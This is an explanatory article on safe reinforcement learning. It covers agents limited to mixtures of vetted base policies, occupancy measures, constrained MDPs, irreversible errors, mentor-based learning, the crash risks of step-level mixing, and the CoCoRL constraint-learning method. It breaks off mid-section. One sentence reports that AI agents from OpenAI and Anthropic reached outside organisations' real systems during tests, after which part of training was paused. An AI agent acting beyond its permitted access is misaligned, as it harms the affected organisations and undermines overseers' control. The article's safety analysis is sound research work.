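# Improving an agent by mixing policies already known to be safe, without exploration

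## Why an agent may be allowed to act only through policies known to be safe

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent is usually a program that controls some system. It observes the system's state, acts, and receives a reward or a penalty. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that turned out well. To learn this way, it has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know. A bad trial in a video game wastes only a few seconds of computing, but in a hospital or a chemical plant it can do irreparable damage.

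One response is to restrict what the agent may do while it learns. Engineers choose a few control rules that they already judge safe, the agent acts only through those rules, and a computer then uses the records to work out a better combination of them. Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*. They asked how much one can gain by combining a fixed set of known control rules, and proposed an algorithm that runs only those rules in the real system.

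### A queue as a decision problem

One example is a queue of jobs waiting for a machine. At each time step, a new job arrives with a fixed probability, and a waiting job leaves with a probability, called the service rate, that a controller chooses. A high service rate keeps the queue short but costs more to run. In the simplest version, the cost of a time step is the queue length plus the service rate.

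The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the number of jobs waiting), a set of actions (the service rates), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a cost for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a cost *t* steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as the same cost now. Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which is equivalent.

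A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Always run slow" is a policy, and so is "run fast when more than ten jobs wait, otherwise toss a coin". The expected cost of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(x_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $x_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time *t*. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so J is a weighted average of the cost per step.

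If the controller knew every transition probability, it could compute the best policy, though this would take a lot of computation if there were many states. Usually it doesn't know all of them. For instance, nobody may know what the machine does after an hour at top speed. Exploration means taking actions to learn their effects, which here means running the machine at top speed for an hour.

### Occupancy measures and safety budgets

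The cost of a policy has a second form, on which the whole offline approach rests. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

$$\nu_\pi(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(x_t = x).$$

Multiplying by the policy's own action probabilities gives the share for each state-action pair, $\mu_\pi(x,a) = \nu_\pi(x)\,\pi(a|x)$. The expected cost is then the sum, over all pairs, of occupancy times cost:

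$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} \mu_\pi(x,a)\, c(x,a).$$

The two formulas for J differ only in the order of summation. The first adds up the costs over time, while the second multiplies the cost in each state by the total time spent there, then adds up the results over all states.

An example is a queue with two states, "short" and "long", that starts in short, with γ = 0.8. Under an always-slow policy, the queue goes from short to long with probability 0.5 at each step, and from long to short with probability 0.25. Under an always-fast policy, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5. Waiting costs 2 per step in the short state and 10 in the long state, and running the machine adds a cost of 1 per step when slow and 4 when fast.

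The queue never starts in the long state, so if it is long now, one step earlier it was either short and grew or long and stayed long. Under the slow policy, the long state's share of time is therefore ν(long) = 0.8 × (0.5 ν(short) + 0.75 ν(long)). The two shares add up to 1, so ν(long) = 0.5. The same calculation for the fast policy gives 0.25.

| Policy | Share short | Share long | Expected cost |
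|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 3 + 0.50 × 11 = 7 |
| Always fast | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 14 = 8 |

An operator who has a policy's occupancy measure can calculate the policy's cost under a new cost function with arithmetic alone. If electricity becomes cheaper, the operator can recompute the last column without running the machine again.

Safety enters the model in the same way. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second cost *d*, the safety cost, and a budget *b*. The task is to find the policy that minimises J(π) subject to

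$$\sum_{x,a} \mu_\pi(x,a)\, d(x,a) \le b.$$

Suppose that a long queue blocks a fire exit. The safety cost is 1 for every step in the long state and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.3. The slow policy has a lower cost than the fast one (7 against 8), but its expected safety cost is 0.5, so the constraint excludes it. The fast policy's expected safety cost is 0.25, which is within the budget.

The budget limits only an average, so individual runs of the fast policy may block the exit for far longer than a quarter of the time. An average is weak protection against an error that nobody can repair. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that constrained MDPs capture irreparable errors when the constraint allows no violation or almost none.

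### Errors that nobody can repair

Nearly all reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) distinguishes several forms of this assumption. Some researchers reset the agent at regular intervals. Others require that every state be reachable from every other, so that there is always a way back. A third group judges the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so the mistake that put it there doesn't count against it. Under any of these assumptions, an agent can try everything without a lasting penalty.

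Real systems often violate these assumptions. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. The arm cannot reach the floor, so learning stops until a person picks the object up. Other failures, such as a fatal car crash, are irreversible even with human help.

Plaut and his co-authors reduce the difficulty to a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, and the agent picks the first action with probability *q*. Over T steps, it loses (1 − *q*)T on average if the first action is the good one, and *q*T if it is the bad one. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more whatever *q* is, so the agent needs information from somewhere other than its own trials.

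Declining to act does not always solve the problem either. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that sees an input each round and either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. They measure success by regret, the gap between the agent's total reward and the best total it could have had.

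The paper's first theorem concerns agents that always act in the first round, as many standard algorithms do because they start by trying every option once. If extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar territory is infinite, such an agent can have infinite expected regret from that one trial. In the second theorem, every input is far from anything familiar. The existing policy may be harmless or ruinous there, and the agent can find out only by trying it. Trying it even once risks a loss proportional to T, the number of rounds, while never trying it may give up a gain of 1 in every round, so regret grows in proportion to T either way. The first theorem relies on an extreme condition, the infinite average, and its result would not hold if losses were capped. The dilemma in the second is harder to escape because it requires only unfamiliar inputs and a possible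 loss that grows with their distance from familiar ones.

Medical treatment and process control are common examples of fields where an agent may be limited to policies known to be safe. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, lists medical treatment among the applications where live interaction may be costly, dangerous or infeasible, and where earlier records are the alternative. A clinic cannot let a program experiment with doses on patients, but it may have years of records from patients treated under its established protocols. Liaw and Plaut put process control and manufacturing robotics in the same category. An operator who has run a reactor on three controller settings for a decade knows a lot about them, and has reason not to let a learning program try a fourth.

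In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside organisations' real systems during tests. Both companies then paused part of their training.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

The arguments so far concern single bad trials, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about the long run. In its setting, an agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the environment could be anything a computer can simulate. The environment never resets, and the agent has no guarantee that it can return to an earlier situation.

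An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of this kind, its expected future reward converges with certainty to the best attainable from its current situation. This requirement is modest, since even an agent in a trap it cannot escape meets it, because no other behavior there would earn more reward. A weaker version requires only that the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best attainable vanish on average over time.

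The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, an assumption called "No Heaven". Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the eleventh try and then give the maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so its experience is identical in both environments. In the second, it misses the maximal reward at every later opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning works for any finite number of tries, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

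If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0 each time it is tried, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as *n* grows. The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed eventually unless destruction becomes impossible at some point. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of the ability to be destroyed incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that can find no way to destroy itself has lost a great deal of ordinary ability.

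The theorem is strong evidence against trying to eventually do as well as possible in whatever world one is in, but it does not show that every limited amount of trial and error ends badly. The destruction could lie arbitrarily far in the future. The theorem also concerns agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and a designer who knows that a machine obeys ordinary mechanics can rule out most of them. The paper notes that destruction might become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that would not amount to real incapacitation. Finally, an agent may decline to be asymptotically optimal. The paper's example is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs and may at some point judge further exploration not worth the risk.

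### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues then construct an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so, and otherwise acts on its own best estimate. They prove that this probability goes to zero and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which reward dispensers lay at least five moves from the start and traps gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, to which it deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. The grid is tiny and the mentor's knowledge of the traps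 was perfect, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it. They also acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is, but when Mentee chooses its own action, it can generalise badly and be destroyed.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers only the risk of catastrophe. The payoff of each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product over all rounds, which is its overall chance of survival. The agent never sees a payoff and can only ask a mentor what the mentor would do. The aim is for both the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's, and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks, to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

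In general, an agent cannot both ask its mentor few questions and stay safe. The proof divides the range of possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in another. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong a fixed share of the time. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, and these risks compound over T rounds, so as T grows the agent's chance of survival goes to zero while the mentor's stays at one.

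The positive result requires two further assumptions. The first, "local generalisation", is that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary algorithms to learn. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learner, but asks for help when the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor endorsed the action the learner now proposes. Under these conditions, both quantities go to zero.

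These rates go to zero slowly when an input has many features. With *n* features, the bound on the number of questions over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). For ten features and a million rounds, that is about 720,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent may ask fewer in practice, but the guarantee still allows it to question the mentor in most rounds.

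The 2025 paper extends the result to MDPs in which some moves are irreversible, the number of states is infinite and the agent has a single life. The agent must also earn reward in this setting. The paper shows that the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. It says this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

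All of this work uses the mentor as the standard for the agent's behavior. If the mentor's policy leads to disaster, an agent that follows it there still satisfies the theorem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this consequence and suggest that where no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The theorems also don't help an agent that has no mentor to ask.

### The bargain

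Cohen and colleagues mention in passing that the mentor could be an existing agent, rather than a person, that people trust to be safe even though it performs poorly. Banijamali and colleagues restrict the agent more. They start with several trusted policies, called base policies, and let the agent act only through them during optimisation.

The operator runs each base policy in the real system, or takes the logs of earlier runs, and uses the records to estimate each policy's occupancy measure and average cost. A computer then searches weighted sums of the occupancy measures for a better policy. This is offline optimisation, which means computing from data or estimates already in hand with no new action in the environment. A later section describes the search method.

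Policy gradient, a common alternative, adjusts the weights on the base policies a little at a time and estimates the effect of each adjustment by running the resulting policy. Banijamali and colleagues point out that some of these intermediate policies may not be safe to run. Running them is also slow, since a complicated system may need a very long run before its average cost settles.

In exchange, the operator gives up any action that none of the base policies takes. If none of them ever serves the queue at the top rate, the records contain no information about that rate, and it can't be computed from the rest of the data. The best policy overall may well be one that no combination of the base policies can produce.

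Some work on constrained MDPs is less strict. It assumes that the agent knows a policy that satisfies the safety constraint with a margin, and lets the agent use that margin to explore. In the two-state queue, the fast policy has an expected safety cost of 0.25 against a budget of 0.3, and no run can have a safety cost above 1. If the controller explores freely in a fraction *q* of its runs and uses the fast policy in the rest, its expected safety cost is at most 0.25(1 − *q*) + *q*, which stays within the budget as long as *q* is at most 1/15. Liaw and Plaut note that results of this kind generally assume a limit on how bad a single step can be and a known margin of safety. Without a limit on the harm, no fraction of exploratory runs is small enough to guarantee that the agent stays within the budget, so it is natural to restrict the agent to policies known to be safe.

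Training in a simulator avoids this restriction because the agent can crash there without causing harm, and designers of driving agents have used simulated exploration for this reason. But the agent learns the simulator's physics and traffic, and any differences from the real ones stay hidden until the policy is used on a real road. Plaut, Zhu and Russell doubt that laboratory training can suffice for a sufficiently general agent, because such an agent will eventually encounter situations that the laboratory did not contain. Records from base policies avoid simulator error because they come from the real system, but a finite number of runs gives only an estimate of an occupancy measure, and the estimates are least accurate in states that the base policies seldom visit.

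### Safety while optimising and safety of the deployed policy

The word "safe" has two meanings here. Safety while optimising means that only policies already judged safe ran during learning. Safety of the deployed policy means that the policy that finally takes over the system stays within its safety budget or never enters a forbidden state.

An agent can be unsafe during optimisation even if its final policy is safe, and vice versa. For example, a team might let a robot destroy itself in a sealed hall, then prove the resulting policy safe before release. Banijamali and colleagues claim that their method is safe during optimisation, because the optimiser takes no actions and only the base policies run until it finishes. This assumes that the base policies are safe, which must be established separately.

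The policy that the optimiser returns has no comparable guarantee. The paper's main theorem bounds that policy's expected cost, but the optimisation problem contains no safety cost or budget. An operator could add the safety cost to the ordinary cost with some weight, but a bound on the total would still allow a low ordinary cost to offset an excessive safety cost, or the reverse. The returned policy also chooses actions with probabilities that no base policy used, so it visits states in different proportions. It may spend much of its time in states that the base policies visited too rarely for anyone to have checked what happens there.

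## Whether a mixture of safe policies is itself safe

The safety of the final policy depends partly on how it combines the base policies. An episode-level mixture picks one base policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. A step-level mixture picks a base policy at random at every time step, always with the same weights, and takes the action that policy chooses. Banijamali and colleagues try to match the best step-level mixture. With two base policies and equal weights, each policy chooses about half of all actions under either scheme, yet the episode-level mixture can be perfectly safe while the step-level mixture crashes in most runs.

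### One draw per run

Suppose there are *m* base policies with occupancy measures $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$, and the draw picks policy *i* with probability $w_i$. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proves the central fact about episode-level mixtures in a few lines, for two policies. Once the draw has picked policy *i*, the agent visits each state-action pair exactly as often as policy *i* does. Averaging over the draw gives

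$$\mu_{\text{mix}}(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \mu_i(x,a).$$

A policy's expected cost is its occupancy times the cost, summed over all state-action pairs, so the mixture's expected cost is the same weighted average of the base policies' expected costs. This also applies to the safety cost, so if every base policy has an expected safety cost of at most *b*, the mixture does too.

With several safety costs, the argument applies to each separately, but every base policy must stay within every budget. For example, if one controller sometimes overheats a tank but never overflows it, and the reverse is true of another, a mixture of the two can overheat or overflow the tank.

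The result covers more than averages because each run of an episode-level mixture is a complete run of one base policy. If no base policy ever enters a forbidden state, neither does the mixture. If each base policy has a disastrous run with probability at most δ, so does the mixture.

The same algebra shows that mixing can't beat the best base policy on a single objective. A weighted average of costs can't be lower than the lowest of them, so an operator whose base policies are all within budget does at least as well by always running the one with the lowest cost.

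Drawing once per run is useful when a policy has to meet several criteria. In the two-state queue of the previous section, the slow policy costs less than the fast one but exceeds the safety budget of 0.3. If the draw picks the fast policy with probability *q*, the mixture's expected share of time in the long state is 0.5 − 0.25*q* and its expected cost is 7 + *q*. At *q* = 0.8, the mixture just meets the budget at a cost of 7.8, compared with 8 for the fast policy alone. But one run in five then uses the slow policy, which blocks the fire exit half the time on average.

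Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use the same device to bring a policy from simulation into the real world. In simulation, their algorithm finds one policy that satisfies the safety constraint with a margin in every task it might meet, along with several candidates that earn more reward but may violate the constraint in the real task. It starts the real task with the safe policy alone, then gives a candidate more and more weight as long as the measured rewards and safety costs agree with the predictions. They prove that, with high probability, every mixture the algorithm runs satisfies the constraint. Here too the constraint holds only on average over the random choice of policy, so some runs may follow an unsafe candidate from start to finish, which may be acceptable if the constraint limits energy use but not if it limits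 fatal collisions.

A mixture can be safe even when none of the policies in it is. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one state and two actions, where only the first step counts. One safety constraint limits the probability of action 1 to at most 1/2, and another does the same for action 2. Always taking the same action violates one of the constraints, so the only safe policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2.

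*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that, for a class of systems whose runs eventually end, an episode-level mixture of *d* + 1 deterministic policies can match whatever any policy achieves on *d* criteria. With one ordinary cost and one safety cost, three policies are enough. But these can be any deterministic policies, so an operator restricted to a few vetted ones may not have the three needed.

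### A fresh draw at every step

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a narrow corridor, two steps from either end. If it changes direction after the first step, it crashes. Policy 1 always goes left and policy 2 always goes right, so each gets the robot out every time.

A step-level mixture that picks policy 1 with probability *w* at each step has four possible runs.

| First step | Second step | Probability | Outcome |
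|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | w² | Exit |
| Left | Right | w(1 − w) | Crash |
| Right | Left | (1 − w)w | Crash |
| Right | Right | (1 − w)² | Exit |

The robot crashes with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), which is one half at *w* = 0.5. An episode-level mixture of the same two policies never crashes, whatever the weights.

The crash probability rises with the length of the corridor. If the robot needs *n* steps in the same direction, the step-level mixture crashes with probability 1 − *w*^*n* − (1 − *w*)^*n*. For ten steps and equal weights, that is 99.8 per cent. If policy 2 has a weight of only 1 per cent, it is still almost 10 per cent.

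Both base policies have an expected safety cost of zero here, so the average of their costs is also zero, but the mixture's expected cost is not. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) states that a policy's expected cost is usually not linear in its action probabilities. The probability of a run is a product of the action probabilities along the way. Averaging the action probabilities before multiplying them gives a different result from averaging the products, and it can give positive probability to runs that no base policy would produce.

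A lemma in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) also helps explain where the danger comes from. In runs of fixed length, any policy that randomises at each step has the same occupancy measure as an episode-level mixture of deterministic policies. This is because the agent could make all its random choices before the run, writing in a table the action it will take if it reaches each state at each time step. Each table is a deterministic policy, and following a randomly filled table is statistically the same as randomising during the run.

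The corridor's table has three entries, for the starting point, one step to the left and one step to the right. That makes eight possible tables, all equally likely at *w* = 0.5. Two of them are the base policies and four lead to a crash. In general, two base policies that disagree in *n* states can be combined state by state into 2^*n* deterministic policies, and the engineers have vetted two of these.

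A step-level mixture can also reach places that no base policy visits. Suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid. One policy always moves right, so it stays on the bottom edge, and the other always moves up, so it stays on the left edge. The mixture moves through the interior, where there may be a pit that neither policy has come near.

Sometimes a step-level mixture does no harm. In the two-state queue, running fast lowers the chance of a long queue at the next step by 0.25, whether the queue is now short or long. Only the total amount of fast running matters, so a step-level mixture has the same expected cost and safety cost as an episode-level mixture with the same weights. Timing does matter in the corridor, because the right action there depends on the earlier one.

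*Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves a more general positive result about average reward over an unlimited run. If several deterministic policies are all optimal, an agent can choose anew among their actions each time it visits a state and still be optimal. The theorem concerns unichain MDPs, in which, roughly speaking, the agent keeps circulating through the same states whatever policy it follows. A policy with a bad action in one of those states would therefore take it repeatedly and lower its average reward. In the corridor, policy 2 never visits the left side, so its bad action there doesn't lower its average. The theorem also doesn't cover irreparable errors such as a crash, because the agent can't resume circulating afterwards.

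### Safety in every state the mixture can reach

Step-level mixing is safe if every base policy's action is safe in every state the mixture can reach. More precisely, there must be a set of states that contains the starting state and no forbidden state, and any action a base policy might take in this set must be certain to keep the agent in it. The agent then never leaves the set, whatever the weights are, even if they change from state to state or from one step to the next.

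A similar condition keeps a mixture within a safety budget. If every action that any base policy might take in a reachable state has an immediate safety cost of at most *b*, then the mixture's expected safety cost is at most *b*, because it is a weighted average of these immediate costs. This condition is much stricter than requiring each base policy to stay within the budget on average over its own runs.

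The corridor fails the condition one step to the left of the start, where policy 2 would turn the robot around. A step-level mixture becomes safe at any weight if policy 1 goes left from the start and policy 2 goes right, but both otherwise continue in whatever direction the robot is already moving. Each new policy still behaves the same as before when it runs alone, so records of the base policies' own runs are not enough to tell the dangerous pair from the harmless one.

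All the base policies must also keep the system within the same safe set. Ahmad and Leahy (2026), in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, study controllers that run one after another, each taking over where the last one stopped. They prove that such controllers can fail if their certificates are for different safe sets, and they give a numerical counterexample.

A point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. One controller is certified to keep the point at or above 0, and another is certified to keep it at or below 1. The point starts at 0.5, which satisfies both limits. The first controller moves it to the right at full speed for two seconds, to 2.5. The point never drops below 0, as the certificate guarantees, but it passes 1 after half a second, which is 1.5 seconds before the second controller takes over.

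Ahmad and Leahy also prove that controllers are safe in any order if they all keep the system within one shared set that lies inside every individual safe set. This works because each handover happens at a state where the next controller's certificate is valid. A step-level mixture is in effect a sequence of very short turns in random order, so the same reasoning applies.

The method builds the shared set from barrier functions, which are positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. It combines the barrier functions for all the constraints into one smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them, and subtracts a small margin. Each controller then changes its intended action only as much as needed to keep the combined function from becoming negative.

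Ahmad and Leahy tested this on 3,000 random problems with a simulated wheeled robot, using two to five constraints and two to six controllers in sequence. When each controller enforced only one constraint, the estimated probability of failure per handover was 0.54 with two constraints and 0.90 with five. With six such controllers, fewer than one run in ten was safe, regardless of the number of constraints. When all the controllers enforced the shared set of constraints, every run was safe.

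The failure estimates are rough because the model behind them treats handovers as independent of each other and assumes that the first controller causes no violation. In the counterexample, however, the violation happens during the first controller's turn. Ahmad and Leahy let the fitted failure rate account for any such cases.

A comparison method made every controller enforce all the constraints separately at every moment. With five constraints and six controllers, only 58 per cent of its runs were safe. Sometimes no available action satisfied every constraint, and the robot fell back on its uncorrected action. The theorem about the shared set also assumes that there is always an action that keeps the system inside the set. Ahmad and Leahy checked this assumption in simulation and leave a general guarantee as an open question.

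### Keeping the safety of a single draw in one policy

It is also possible to keep the averages of an episode-level mixture in a policy that randomises at each step. The policy must then use different weights in different states. Its action probabilities are

$$\bar\pi(a|x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x,a)}{\sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x)},$$

where $\nu_i(x)$ is the share of time that policy *i* spends in state *x*. In effect, the agent draws a base policy at each step, but a policy that rarely visits the current state gets little weight there, and one that never visits it gets none. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* uses this construction and proves that the resulting policy's occupancy measure is exactly the weighted average of the originals.

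In the corridor, the combined policy chooses a direction at random at the start. Only policy 1 ever visits the state one step to the left, so the combined policy always continues left from there. It always continues right on the other side, and never crashes.

In the queue, the version with 80 per cent weight on the fast policy runs fast with probability 6/7 when the queue is short and 2/3 when it is long. Its expected cost is 7.8 and its expected share of time in the long state is 0.3, the same as for the episode-level mixture. But one run in five no longer follows the slow policy throughout. Every run now starts with the same expected safety cost, although chance still makes some runs worse than others.

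The construction requires the state to include everything relevant to safety. If the robot's state included only how many steps it had taken, and not which way it had gone, the combined policy would toss a coin at both steps and crash half the time.

The combined policy has the average occupancy measure of the base policies, so it also has their average cost and can't beat the best of them on a single objective. Signed occupancy mixtures, described in a later section, avoid this limit by allowing negative weights, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be an average of safe policies.

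### Safe policies that nobody has demonstrated

Lindner and colleagues show how to certify as safe some policies that are not mixtures of known safe ones. In their driving example, engineers find it hard to write down every rule of safe driving, but they can record many drivers who follow those rules while heading to different places and preferring different speeds. The method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), uses such records to infer which other policies must also be safe.

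CoCoRL describes each policy by a list of features, which are quantities measured at every step, such as whether a car is too close to another. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of these quantities over a run. The method assumes that each unknown safety cost is a weighted sum of the features, so a policy's expected safety cost is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations.

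Suppose a new policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrations' feature expectations. By the same averaging argument as before, each of its expected safety costs is the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs. Every demonstrator was within budget, so the new policy is too. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, if each demonstration is a pin on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. Any policy whose feature expectations fall in the hull is safe, however it chooses its actions.

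Lindner and colleagues also prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further information. The hull has straight edges, or flat faces when there are more than two features, and each corresponds to a linear limit on the feature expectations. These limits could be the true safety constraints, since all the demonstrations satisfy them, and any policy outside the hull would violate at least one. The real constraints may well be looser, but the demonstrations alone aren't enough to establish that.

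How much the hull allows depends on the choice of features. Lindner and colleagues do not draw this contrast, but it follows from their definitions. One option is to use the full occupancy measure, with one feature for every state-action pair. A policy in the hull then has an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of the demonstrators'. Under any reward function that depends on states and actions, its reward is the same weighted average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best demonstration.

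With only a few safety features, the hull can contain behavior that isn't a mixture of the demonstrations. For example, the corridor could have a third exit, straight ahead, with a reward of 10, while the left and right exits are worth 1 each. The demonstrations only go left or right. If the hull is defined by full occupancy measures, going straight lies outside it, and the best reward inside it is 1. If the only feature is whether the robot crashes, both demonstrations have value 0 and so does going straight, so the policy that goes straight is in the hull and earns 10.

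However, the chosen features must include every relevant danger. If there is a pit behind the third exit and no feature measures falling into pits, going straight still appears safe. Full occupancy measures avoid this risk for any danger that depends on the states and actions in the model, but they allow no improvement on a single objective.

### How the method performed

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. They used full occupancy measures as features and averaged the results over 100 random trials. CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, whose reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew.

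They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then optimises for it. None of the three versions they tried learned safe policies. This approach can't guarantee safety because, without a constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal for the inferred reward, and in the coin-toss example the only safe policy is random.

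Another comparison method picked the best of the demonstrated policies for each new reward. On the original grids, including tests with new goals, it matched CoCoRL exactly, as expected when the features are full occupancy measures. The methods differed when the grid's behavior changed. The agent made a random move 20 per cent of the time during the demonstrations but always moved as intended in the test. The copied policies then visited the restricted cells too often, whereas CoCoRL computed a new policy for the changed grid and stayed safe.

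The second test used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The features were four unwanted events: speeding, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. The synthetic demonstrations came from controllers optimised for different destinations and preferences. In one experiment, the demonstrations included only left and right turns, and the test rewarded going straight. CoCoRL found safe policies that went straight, while a copy of the best demonstration could only turn. In another experiment, the other drivers were defensive in the demonstrations but aggressive in the test. CoCoRL again stayed within the constraints, while the copied policies violated them.

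With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards. When the hull was small, its search sometimes found no policy inside it, and CoCoRL fell back on a controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. Every policy it did find in the hull satisfied the true constraints. But "safe" here allows collisions, provided they occur in fewer than 5 per cent of steps, and each setting had only five random trials.

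These results assume that the demonstrators were safe and that the records are good enough to estimate their feature expectations, which a later section discusses. CoCoRL also needs a way to search the hull for a good policy. On the grids, Lindner and colleagues used linear programming, which requires knowing all the transition probabilities. For driving, they used a method that tries many controllers, keeps the best and generates new ones similar to them. Many of the controllers tried early in the search may violate the constraints. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real road it would be the kind of trial and error that restricting the agent to base policies is meant to prevent.

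## Vetting the base policies, and what happens if one is unsafe

The previous section mostly assumed that each base policy was safe when run alone. Engineers have four main grounds for believing this. The policy may have a long record without failures, pass a statistical test on logged data, or stay safe under every plausible model of the system. If none of these is available, a filter can block its unsafe actions as it runs. Each ground supports a different claim about safety, and some of these grounds no longer hold once the policy becomes part of a mixture.

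### A record without failures

Suppose a policy has completed 3,000 episodes, meaning separate runs from start to finish, and has never failed. If it fails in a fraction *p* of episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance drops to 5 per cent at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

With no failures in 3,000 episodes, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. A single failure would have raised that bound to about 0.16 per cent.

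A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is high for a system that runs often. A policy with that rate has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 episodes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the operator would need about three million episodes without a failure, so a record of use is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The episodes may also not be independent. For example, 3,000 drives on the same dry road provide much weaker evidence of safety than 3,000 drives in varied weather.

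The bound gets weaker if it has to cover several policies at once. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that if each test wrongly passes a policy with probability at most δ, testing two policies can produce an error with probability 2δ. With 20 policies and δ = 5 per cent, the sum reaches 100 per cent, so there is no joint guarantee. The operator can restore one by reducing δ to 0.25 per cent for each policy, a twentieth of the original 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.0025 then gives a bound of about 0.2 per cent, which holds for all 20 policies at once with 95 per cent confidence. Getting back to 0.1 per cent would take about 6,000 episodes per policy, or 120,000 in total.

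### A bound from another policy's logs

A policy that has never run has no record. Thomas and colleagues show how to test such a policy on the logs of other policies. They rescale the total reward of each logged run to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply it by an importance weight:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|x_t)}{\pi_{\text{logged}}(a_t|x_t)}.$$

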